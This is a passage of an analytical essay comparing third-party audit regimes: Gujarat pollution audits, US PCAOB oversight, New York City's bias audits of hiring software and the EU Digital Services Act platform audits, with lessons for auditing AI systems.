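Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They also warn that two years is a short time and that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

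Gujarat adopted much of the package statewide in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random and plants pay a fixed price, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network the four economists belong to. A plant can evidently pay for its own audit without controlling it, as long as it chooses neither the auditor nor the fee. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a summary by 3ie, which helped fund the trial, adds that academic auditors recheck the work, but it does not list the accuracy bonus among the reforms. 3ie attributes the adoption partly to an unusual consensus among the regulator, the plants and even the auditors that the old system did not work.

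### More inspections or better information

If private audits are unreliable, a government could send more of its own inspectors. The same economists tested this in Gujarat at about the same time. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the rate of inspections at some plants and chose the targets of the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

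The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials planned themselves. Officials inspected half the plants less than once a year, but might visit those they expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. The economists used the results to model the regulator's choices, and estimated that an inspection chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but it supports the targeted inspections that even critics of risk-based regulation tend to accept.

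Random selection was useful in the audit trial because it stopped plants from choosing their own auditors, and plants wanted lenient ones. In the inspection trial, it replaced the judgment of officials who were looking for the worst polluters. Those officials still had poor information about who was polluting, and the 2018 paper concludes that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Honest audits could supply some of that information.

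### The American answer after Enron

The United States reformed its financial audits without changing who pays. The energy company Enron had overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned consulting fees from Enron and feared losing a lucrative client. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises.

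An accounting firm must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) before it can audit a company listed in the United States. PCAOB inspectors review the working papers from some of the firm's audits to see whether the auditors followed professional standards. The PCAOB can fine firms and individuals or bar them from auditing public companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also limits the other services a firm may sell to the companies it audits.

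Companies still pay their auditors. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favor of forcing companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress required only the lead audit partner to rotate. Raji and colleagues describe the evidence on rotation as mixed. One study found few benefits, although companies corrected their published accounts more often in the first two years after a new partner arrived, perhaps because the new partner noticed old errors. A new auditor also has to spend time learning how the client works.

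| System | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat before the reform | The plant | The plant, at a negotiated price | The regulator, though it rarely did |
| Gujarat trial | The researchers, at random | A central pool, at a fixed price | Engineering colleges |
| Gujarat since 2015 | Software, at random | The plant, at a fixed price | Academic auditors |
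| US listed companies | The company | The company | The PCAOB |

The PCAOB's inspections seem to improve audits. Raji and colleagues cite one study that found that auditors the PCAOB could inspect did better work than those it was not allowed to inspect, most of whom audited foreign companies. Another study they cite found that inspections drove some lower-quality auditors out of the market. This evidence is weaker than a randomized trial, because auditors in countries that block American inspectors may differ in other ways.

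*Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that PCAOB staff saw audit quality continue to improve in 2025 across a broad range of firms. But a falling deficiency rate can mean that auditors have improved or that inspectors have become less demanding. The PCAOB has no equivalent of the check used in Gujarat, where researchers could compare auditors' readings with actual pollution levels.

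In 2025 some lawmakers tried and failed to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC. The SEC already appoints the board's five members and must approve its budget and standards. In January 2026 it appointed four new members, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chairman Atkins expects new PCAOB members to bring board back* (2026). The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired partner of Ernst & Young, one of the largest firms the PCAOB inspects. Most people who understand audits well enough to oversee them have worked for audit firms, so a board that guards against auditor capture could itself be captured by the firms it inspects.

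Thomson Reuters' *SEC approves PCAOB's 2026 budget with major cuts to spending* (2026) puts the PCAOB's 2026 budget at $362.1 million, 9.4 percent less than in 2025. The cuts include $6 million from inspections and $4 million from enforcement, according to *'A New Day at the PCAOB'*, a briefing by the law firm Gunderson Dettmer. Most of the money comes from a levy on listed companies and brokers, so the PCAOB does not depend on money from the firms it inspects. The levy does not protect it from an SEC that wants a smaller overseer.

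Logothetis is also changing how the PCAOB works. In June, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (Cohn, 2026) described plans to revamp inspections. In August, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the PCAOB would close its Office of the Investor Advocate. But in November the PCAOB created five specialist enforcement units, which *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* (Prickett, 2026) describes as a way to strengthen its investigations. It is too early to tell whether oversight will become weaker overall.

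### Proposals for AI

Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in fields including finance, medicine and transport to see what AI auditing could adopt. They found that wherever auditees choose and pay their auditors, someone at least accredits the auditors, but AI auditing had no accreditation system. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, hired the audit firm ORCAA, controlled the scope of the audit, and made people sign a nondisclosure agreement to read the results. ORCAA reviewed HireVue's documents for one assessment and did not independently test its data or models.

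The paper's first main proposal is a national incident reporting system, where anyone could report harm from an algorithm. Such reports can help decide what to audit. Complaints about nursing homes, for example, predict how the homes will do at their next inspection. But people in poorer neighborhoods are less likely to complain about some local problems, so officials would have to correct for lower reporting by some groups.

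The second proposal is an audit oversight board modeled on the PCAOB. It would set standards for auditors, discipline those who broke them, and decide whether auditors must rotate or stop selling other services to the organizations they audit. On payment, Raji and colleagues would go further than US financial regulation. They see significant benefits in having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or in paying auditors from a central fund, and they cite the Gujarat trial.

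The third is access that a public body arranges, so the company does not decide what an auditor may see. The board could vet auditors and let them query a system through a controlled connection. NIST already tests face recognition software in a similar way without exposing the companies' models. Raji and colleagues consider lack of access the most significant weakness of AI auditing. They would open accreditation to journalists, law firms and public interest groups as well as academics, and put at least summaries of all audit reports in a central register.

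In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim and colleagues (2024) argue that publishing more auditing standards can do harm, because inconsistent standards multiply and companies ignore them. They want a permanent board to develop auditing methods and update them as AI changes. This board would define a good audit, while an oversight board would check whether auditors did one. The PCAOB does both. For AI, the standards have to come first, because an oversight board can't fairly discipline auditors for breaking rules that don't exist. But without an enforcer, a standards board could add yet another standard that companies ignore.

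### Public or private auditors

Government inspectors have no clients to lose, but Raji and colleagues expect private auditors to do most AI auditing because it needs far more people and expertise than government agencies have. They prefer accreditation by a professional body to government licensing, since licensing tends to reduce the number of people who can offer a service and the evidence that it raises quality is mixed. Governments can also choose something in between, such as California's registry of AI auditors.

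Public bodies have also missed serious faults. NIST tested face recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups, and started only after the Gender Shades study. The US Food and Drug Administration has largely relied on companies' own test results for medical AI. Officials are vulnerable to capture as well. Research on food safety suggests that inspectors who visit the same business repeatedly often learn more about it but face more social pressure, and sometimes bribes.

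The Gujarat results suggest that who chooses auditors, pays them and rechecks their work matters more than who employs them. The auditors were private firms before and during the trial, and many of the same firms became more honest when the terms of their work changed. A public authority still had to run the system and punish the polluters.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A second technician can check a pollution auditor's reading by measuring the same substance at the same outlet a few days later. A large gap between the two readings suggests that one of them is wrong. No instrument can measure whether a company's accounts are honest, but financial auditors have detailed standards, so an inspector can read the working papers and judge whether the auditor did the job properly.

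Some AI systems are close to the pollution case. An authority could assign an auditor to the bank's loan software at random, pay a fixed fee, and have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests on the same version with the same applicants. If the auditor reported a gap of 3 percentage points in rejection rates between men and women and the second team found a gap of 9, the auditor would have to explain the difference.

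Much of what people want to know about AI can't be measured with an instrument or judged against a settled standard. Two auditors testing whether a chatbot's safeguards would stop a determined criminal might try different attacks and reach opposite conclusions, even if both worked honestly and well. Paying auditors a bonus for accuracy could then do harm, because it would reward them for agreeing with whoever rechecks their work. They would learn to run the usual tests and not report unusual faults.

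Inspectors can disagree even when they apply the same written rules. In one study that Raji and colleagues cite, food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time about how to apply the health code. In a randomized trial, training and peer review made inspections more consistent. An AI standards board could start by giving several auditors the same system and measuring how often they agree. It should not try to write a rule for every situation, since very detailed standards can encourage auditors to tick boxes without thinking.

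The small number of AI auditors is another problem. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, and more of them wanted to join the new system than it could use. Far fewer organizations can examine the most advanced AI models, and assigning one of three auditors at random gives little protection if all three hope to sell other services to the same developers. Auditors also need time to learn how a developer works. For complex audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year.

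But independent payment does not require a meter. A levy on AI companies could pay for audits of chatbot safeguards as easily as for audits of loan software, and an authority could choose the auditor in both cases. Rechecking the auditor's work is harder to transfer. Where nobody can repeat a measurement, a second auditor would have to review the first one's tests, notes and reasoning, as PCAOB inspectors do. The quality of that review would depend on standards that AI auditors have yet to agree on.

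## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City was the first place to require independent bias audits of commercial AI systems. The City Council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021, after several years of trying to regulate the software that the city's own departments used. The council assigned the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which mainly enforces consumer law, to write the detailed rules. DCWP delayed enforcement twice and began it on July 5, 2023.

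### What the law requires of employers

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", which are programs that use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, rank or classify applicants for a job or promotion. A tool counts only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that, under DCWP's rules, a tool meets this test when an employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people reached in another way.

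Suppose two companies buy the same program to score applicants. The first bases 40 percent of its decision on the score, 30 percent on an interview and 30 percent on experience, so the law covers it. The second bases 30 percent on the score and 40 percent on the interview, so the law doesn't apply, even if the program rejects the same people at both companies.

The research institute Data & Society objected to this test while DCWP was still drafting it. Its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* points out that the Council wanted to cover tools that assist human judgment, while the draft covered only those that replace it entirely or predominantly. Employers mostly use these tools to narrow down candidates, and a person makes the final choice.

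An employer with a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity, including combinations such as Black women. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also notify candidates at least 10 business days before using the tool and explain how to ask for a different process. The employer can refuse such a request unless another law, such as disability law, requires an alternative.

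The law places these duties on employers because most software makers are outside the city's jurisdiction. But the makers usually have the model and much of the data that an auditor needs, and the law doesn't require them to share either.

Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. The true maximum is unclear because the law does not specify whether violations are counted per tool, per job posting or per applicant. If they were counted per applicant, the fines could be many times larger.

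### The impact ratio

Auditors have to report one main statistic, the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the women and 80 of the men. The selection rates are 50/200 = 0.25 for women and 80/200 = 0.40 for men. The impact ratio for women is 0.25/0.40 = 0.625, so women are 62.5 percent as likely as men to advance. The ratio for men is 1 by definition because they have the highest selection rate.

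When a tool scores applicants without selecting any, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median of all applicants.

US employment lawyers usually compare impact ratios with 0.8, a threshold known as the four-fifths rule. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination, generally regards a lower ratio as evidence that a hiring method harms a group. The threshold is a rule of thumb, so an employer may be able to justify a ratio of 0.625, and an employer with a ratio of 0.85 can still be sued.

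Local Law 144 contains no such threshold, so the auditor performs the prescribed calculations, but a tool can't fail the audit. The employer in the example could publish its 0.625 ratio, keep using the tool, and still comply with the city's law. The Council expected applicants to avoid employers that published bad results, which would lead those employers to look for fairer software.

### What the ratio cannot show

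An impact ratio doesn't measure whether a tool chooses people who can do the job. Software that picked applicants at random would score close to 1. No law makes employers publish the same figures for human recruiters, so an applicant who sees a ratio of 0.85 and asks for a human reviewer could be choosing the more biased option without knowing it.

Missing demographic data can change an audit's result. Suppose 80 of 200 women and 90 of 200 men advance, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.89. Another 100 applicants did not state their sex, and 30 of them advanced. If 60 of these applicants were women, none of whom advanced, the selection rates would be 80/260 for women and 120/240 for men, and the ratio would fall to 0.62. This is an extreme case, but Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing the Audits* that many published results could conceal a ratio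 below 0.8 in this way.

Employers can also combine their data with those of other companies that use the same software. Suppose one company advances 30 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men, while another advances 60 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men. Each company has a ratio of 0.5 for the sex it advances less often. Together they advance 90 of 200 women and 90 of 200 men, so the audit of their combined data reports a ratio of 1.

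For tools that score applicants, comparing how often each group scores above the median may miss disparities in who gets an interview. If 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men score above the median, the ratio of the two rates is 1. But an employer that interviews only the 20 highest scorers might see 18 men and 2 women. Gerchick and colleagues criticize the audits for using measures that do not match how employers use the tools, and for sometimes relying on test data rather than records of real applicants.

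The law also leaves out age and disability. In 2023 the EEOC settled its first case about algorithmic hiring bias, against the tutoring company iTutorGroup, whose software rejected older applicants. A Local Law 144 audit would not have had to check for age bias. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, because a few people can distort a small group's ratio. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, employers omitted 20 percent of the ratios for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups.

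Even with a fixed formula, auditors have to make many choices. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the rules do not specify how an auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An audit can exclude some periods of past data if the summary discloses this. Two honest auditors could therefore report different ratios for the same tool.

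### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Few employers published an audit or a notice. In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. The researchers had drawn the employers at random from a list made up mostly of companies that hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships. Students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer and recorded anything that might be an audit or a notice, which the researchers then checked.

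The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The students often found the search frustrating, because employers had put the documents in website footers, FAQs or long pages of other legal notices.

These figures do not show that 95 percent of employers broke the law, because some may not have used hiring software or may have used it in a way the rules don't cover. Others may have sent the notice only to applicants, and the students did not apply. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer needed one. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

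Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which looked suspiciously good. The tools may really have been that fair, but some people interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work*, thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below 0.8. For that study, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023. Several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it.

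An employer can have a financial reason to hide a bad audit. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 could help the EEOC or a rejected applicant bring a discrimination case, which may cost far more than the city's fine. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool. The interviews are secondhand evidence about unpublished audits, but together with the financial incentive, they make it likely that the published ratios overstate how fair the tools are.

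More audits appeared later, but not many. By early November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2 percent of the 500 largest US companies had published one, while more than 98 percent used software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Much of that software is probably not covered by the law, so the gap does not measure violations. Some employers replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, which erased the record of whether a tool had improved.

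*Auditing Work* also reports that auditors struggled to get data from employers and software makers, and disagreed about who could legitimately call themselves an auditor. The law requires auditors to have no financial stake in the employer or the tool, but it leaves employers to find and pay their own auditors, which creates a conflict of interest.

### The state checks the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 through June 2025. The Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective".

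DCWP received very few complaints in those two years, as the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) note in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*. In September 2024 a DCWP spokesperson told Columbia News Service that the agency had received none (*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, 2024). To test whether complaints were getting lost, the state auditors called 311, the city's telephone line for public services. According to DLA Piper, 75 percent of the test calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which advises employers on bias audits.

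The state auditors also repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies. DCWP had found one problem, but the state auditors found at least 17 potential violations, which involved the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. DCWP had not used its formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, which was supposed to supply the expertise that DCWP lacked.

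Nobody had fully investigated the 17 potential violations, so some may turn out to be lawful. But the sample was favorable to the city. DCWP had taken the 32 companies from Cornell researchers' and the American Civil Liberties Union's lists of employers that had published an audit, so the sample excluded companies that used a covered tool and published nothing.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training and tracking, help from the technology office, and more thorough reviews that could include interviews and demonstrations of the software. But it declined to study why so few people complained or to set up ways to find violations without a complaint.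 It also would not commit to fully investigating the potential violations the state auditors had found.

The lack of evidence of widespread violations means little, because the agency had hardly looked for any. The refusals also leave the main weakness in place, since better handling of complaints helps only if people know enough to complain.

### Why so few people complained

On its web page about the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, DCWP invites people to report an employer that used a tool without the required audit. To do so, applicants have to know that the employer used a tool. They are most likely to know if they received a notice, and an employer that sends notices has probably arranged an audit too. Applicants to a company that ignores the law get a rejection or no reply, without being told about the tool.

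Even an applicant who learns about the software can't tell whether the law covers it, because that depends on how much weight the recruiters gave to its score. Only the employer knows that, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging what the employer says. DCWP would have to ask how the company makes its hiring decisions and then judge whether to believe the reply.

The definition became this narrow partly because of industry pressure, according to Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, who analyzed the 46 comments DCWP received in its final round of consultation. Thirteen came from civil society groups, and most of the rest came from companies or their lawyers. Some of the researchers had themselves commented on the rules, so they were not neutral. The journalist Hilke Schellmann told Columbia News Service that many employers avoid the law by pointing to some human involvement. Under DCWP's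 rules, human involvement alone does not exempt an employer, but a company can still rely on that claim if nobody checks it.

Wright and colleagues write that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely used it. The Comptroller seems to have the better argument, at least about simple checks. DCWP did not need a complaint to review the websites of 32 companies, and it could have searched court cases and federal complaints for the names of other employers that use such tools.

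DCWP also seems to have considered the law a poor fit for the agency. In testimony to the City Council, it called the subject "an issue area outside the scope of the agency" and described an "education-first" approach. With so few complaints and hardly any other checks, the expected penalty was close to zero, whatever the maximum fine. An employer that cared only about money would have had little reason to pay for an audit, and even less reason to publish unfavorable results.

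### The case for the law

Wright and colleagues see some value in the law. It created one of the first markets for audits of AI systems, where auditors could test their methods on real products. It also forced some employers to ask what their software does and whether they need it. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City.

When a company stops using hiring software, applicants may or may not benefit. If its recruiters are more biased than the software was, discrimination increases even though there is less "algorithmic bias" in the city.

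Some firms did build a business around the law. Eticas, for example, developed a program that automates the required calculations. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino of Eticas describe problems they ran into, including the law's data requirements, the groups it covers and its reliance on impact ratios. They hope other cities and states will learn from these problems. This kind of practical knowledge is hard to get without a law that requires audits.

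The published audits also helped researchers and lawmakers by giving outsiders something to check. Without them, Gerchick and colleagues could not have shown how much missing data matters, and the state auditors could not have compared their findings with DCWP's. But the law was meant to protect job seekers, and there is no good evidence that it has reduced discrimination against them.

Several fixes to the law would be fairly simple. Wright and colleagues would extend it to any system that turns data about applicants into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Two companies using the same program would then have the same duties. Wright and colleagues also suggest a minimum impact ratio and a public register where every employer would file its audit in a standard format. Gerchick and colleagues also want a central register, and they want it to preserve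 old reports.

With a register, an inspector could compare a software maker's customer list with a list of audits in an afternoon, although the register alone would not reveal employers that report nothing. Employers could meet a minimum ratio by dropping the data or time periods that make their tool look bad, so a minimum would also require someone to recheck the audits.

### What changed in 2026

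DCWP has changed more than the law has. Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration appointed a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the FTC. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a briefing for companies by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that DCWP also has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The briefing lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

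The agency has also shown that it can act without waiting for complaints. In February, DCWP (2026) announced citywide inspections of employment agencies and sent compliance notices to more than 270 of them. That campaign concerned agencies that prey on job seekers, not hiring software, but DCWP could send employers a similar letter asking which tools they use and how they weigh the scores. More money and a tougher commissioner make stricter enforcement of Local Law 144 possible, but are not evidence that it has started.

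The City Council has moved more slowly. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, and adds no duties for private companies. *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), a bill introduced in May and summarized by intro.nyc, would create an office of AI oversight inside DCWP with an online portal for complaints about violations of consumer protection law. People could use the portal instead of the telephone line that misdirected the state's test calls, but a rejected applicant would not learn from it that software was involved. In October the Council held its first citywide hearing on AI. The week before, Levine had outlined a strategy that emphasized enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

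Cunningham and Witt describe an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that forbids employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. New York City's law has no such ban, but Illinois does not require a yearly audit to detect violations. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect for hiring tools in October 2027, borrows from New York City's approach but drops the bias audit. Employers there will have to give applicants a detailed notice, and when someone sues for discrimination, the court may consider whether the employer tested its software for bias. This gives Connecticut employers a reason to test their software and keep records of good results, whereas New York City employers have a reason to avoid posting bad results on their websites.

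## Yearly audits of large platforms under the EU Digital Services Act

Auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) judge whether a company has complied with dozens of duties, including a broad duty to find and reduce the harm its service could do to society. New York City's auditors, by contrast, calculate one ratio for one kind of software. The DSA covers online platforms and search engines, whose recommendation, moderation and advertising systems rely heavily on AI. Its strictest rules apply to services that at least 45 million people in the EU use each month, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, decides which services qualify and enforces these rules itself.

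### A self-assessment with an outside check

Under Article 34, each of these services must assess its "systemic risks" at least once a year. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. The service must also assess them before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. Article 35 requires it to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds.

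Article 37 adds an outside check to this self-assessment by requiring the company to pay for an independent audit every year. The audit covers the risk duties and most of the company's other duties under the Act, such as explaining why it removed a post. If the result is not fully positive, the auditor recommends changes. The company then has a month to write an "audit implementation report", which lists the changes it will make and justifies any it refuses. Article 42 requires the company to publish the risk assessment, the audit and the implementation report, though it may remove confidential passages.

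Platforms had published reports about themselves for years, but outsiders could not verify them. Zornetta (2026) therefore counts the audits among the Act's most significant innovations.

### The rules for auditors

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed audit rules. The company chooses its auditor and must first check that the auditor is independent and competent. Under the Act, the auditor may not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and it must promise not to sell any in the next 12. Its fee may not depend on the result. The same auditor may audit a platform for up to 10 years in a row, so this limit will not force any platform to change auditors until the 2030s.

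The company must explain its algorithms to the auditor and let the auditor see all necessary data, question staff, enter its premises and use its testing environments. The company may not influence the auditor's methods.

The auditor must reach a "reasonable level of assurance", which means high but not absolute confidence. For every duty, the auditor examines the company's internal controls and analyzes whether the company complied. The auditor is required to test the algorithms only if it has reasonable doubts or considers tests necessary.

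The auditor then reaches one of three conclusions on each duty:

- "Positive" means that the company complied.
- "Positive with comments" means that it complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks about the company's benchmarks.
- "Negative" means that it did not comply.

An auditor who cannot reach reasonable assurance must explain why. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a company that fails 1 duty out of 80 gets the same overall opinion as one that fails 40.

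The benchmarks are the company's own measures of compliance. For example, where the Act requires a decision "without undue delay", a company might define this as within 72 hours. Under the Delegated Regulation, auditors base their criteria on these benchmarks, which gives the company some influence over the standard it must meet.

### X's recommender system, from criterion to answer

The first audit of X (formerly Twitter), by the consultancy FTI Consulting, shows how a finding moves through this process. The criterion came from Article 34, which requires a platform to consider how its recommender system, the software that chooses which posts each user sees, influences systemic risks.

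*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that X's auditor, FTI, found that X had not properly assessed the influence of its recommender system. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. X counted this policy only as a way of reducing risk, but FTI expected it to consider as well that leaving the posts online could increase risk. FTI reached negative conclusions on both how X assessed risks and how it reduced them.

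X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, saying that the Commission was already investigating the same duties, that the meaning of those duties was uncertain, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. For the next audit, X hired another firm, BDO, which reached no conclusion on the duties under investigation, so its report neither confirmed nor rejected FTI's findings.

Of the 19 services that had published two rounds of reports by late 2025, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors. X had received the most critical report, though it may have had other reasons to change firms. Albert asks whether auditor capture has already occurred in the system.

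Other auditors checked recommender systems less critically. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, including how they checked the duty to let users change how the system chooses content for them. At YouTube, the accounting firm EY compared recommendations before and after changing the settings and found that the settings had an effect, but did not report how large it was. At Facebook and Instagram, EY established that the option existed and was easy to reach.

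KPMG, which audited TikTok, reported that it "could not obtain sufficient evidence" about all the changes TikTok had made to its recommender systems during the year. TikTok received a negative conclusion, while the other three platforms received positive ones on evidence that Solarova and colleagues consider comparably thin. Auditors who admit the limits of their tests may therefore make their clients look worse, but four reports by two firms are too few to establish a general pattern.

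### What three rounds of audits found

The first 19 audit reports came out in late 2024. EY, KPMG and Deloitte, three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, wrote 17 of them. According to an article by KPMG staff in the journal Compact, every report except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compared 23 reports from the second round. Nineteen services received a negative overall opinion. The pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive opinion, and Snapchat received a positive one with comments. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. The shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX had not published a report by December 2025.

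The conclusions on individual duties look much better than the overall opinions.

| Conclusions on individual duties | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

These shares add to 100 percent because they leave out the duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. The second round included four services that had not been audited before, so the two columns do not cover the same set of services.

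The improvement was uneven. Negative conclusions about recommender systems disappeared, but the share of services that failed to properly notify people of decisions about content they had reported rose from 15 to 43 percent. The share that failed to prioritize reports from "trusted flaggers", organizations with recognized expertise in spotting illegal content, rose from zero to 23 percent. Auditors can evidently find violations when a duty is concrete enough to check against records.

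In the second round of audits, auditors reached no conclusion for 17 or 18 percent of services on each of the main duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. KPMG attributes this to Commission investigations of several social media platforms.

The auditors reason that the Commission may hold evidence they have not seen. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO, advised its members to withhold conclusions in many cases where a duty is under investigation. Albert suspects that the auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. The judge and legal scholar Daniel Holznagel rejects the practice in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), pointing out that Article 37 contains no exception for duties under investigation. EY skipped 14 provisions at Facebook while stating that Facebook had cooperated fully.

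Holznagel has the better argument. Someone else might always know more than the auditor, and the audit rules treat outside warnings as a reason for more testing. FTI also showed that an auditor could reach conclusions during an investigation. The Commission could settle the question by telling auditors what it expects, but it had not done so by December 2025.

Companies were still publishing the third round of reports at the beginning of December 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Pornhub again refused to verify the age of everyone who visits its site, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and push people toward less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and found for the second year in a row that Pornhub was failing to protect minors.

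The new risk assessments also still have some of the weaknesses of self-assessment. The Commission is investigating whether Grok, the chatbot built into X, generated sexual images of people without their consent. X's assessment acknowledges that AI makes such images cheaper to produce, but treats them mostly as images made elsewhere and then posted on X.

### Checking paperwork against the platform's own benchmarks

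Holznagel expected the auditors to explain what each duty requires and then test whether the company met it. In the Facebook audit, EY mostly copied the text of the law as its criterion and added definitions from Meta, Facebook's owner, where Meta had supplied them. EY's contract with Meta said that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel found no instance where EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

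One of these definitions concerns children. The Act bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. Solarova and colleagues found that EY's audit used the user's stated age as the test of reasonable certainty. Under that definition, a 13-year-old who enters a false birth date would pass as an adult, and the auditor would have no violation to report. Meta had stopped showing advertisements to users it identified as minors, but that does not help children it mistakes for adults.

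Very large platforms must offer a recommender feed that does not depend on profiling. Campaigners had complained that Facebook's version was "non-sticky", meaning that the user's choice did not last. EY's report did not raise the problem, though an auditor could have checked the complaint in minutes by choosing the option, closing the app and reopening it.

The audits of systemic risk mostly examined procedures. At YouTube, EY inspected how the company scored the likelihood and severity of each risk, but apparently did not make its own estimates. EY also declined to give any assurance about the design, operation and monitoring of YouTube's algorithms. KPMG and Deloitte included similar disclaimers in their reports.

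The rules are partly responsible for auditors' caution. An auditor who finds that a company meets its own benchmarks, but has doubts about the benchmarks, is supposed to conclude "positive with comments". Holznagel argues that auditors may use a company's metrics but not its interpretation of the law, since otherwise they check compliance with the company's opinion. The Delegated Regulation gives this view some support, because it also requires auditors to analyze whether the measures against systemic risks are effective, which they cannot do by reviewing procedures alone. But audit firms that want to avoid difficult judgments can cite wording in the regulation to justify doing so.

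Defenders reply that the first audits had no precedents and that standards are improving with each round. KPMG found that by the second round most companies had general frameworks for assessing risk, and auditors had moved on to criticizing how companies document new products. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, so auditors no longer have to rely on a platform's own definition of adequate protection for children. The guidelines say that asking users to state their age is not enough, and Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their practices with the guidelines.

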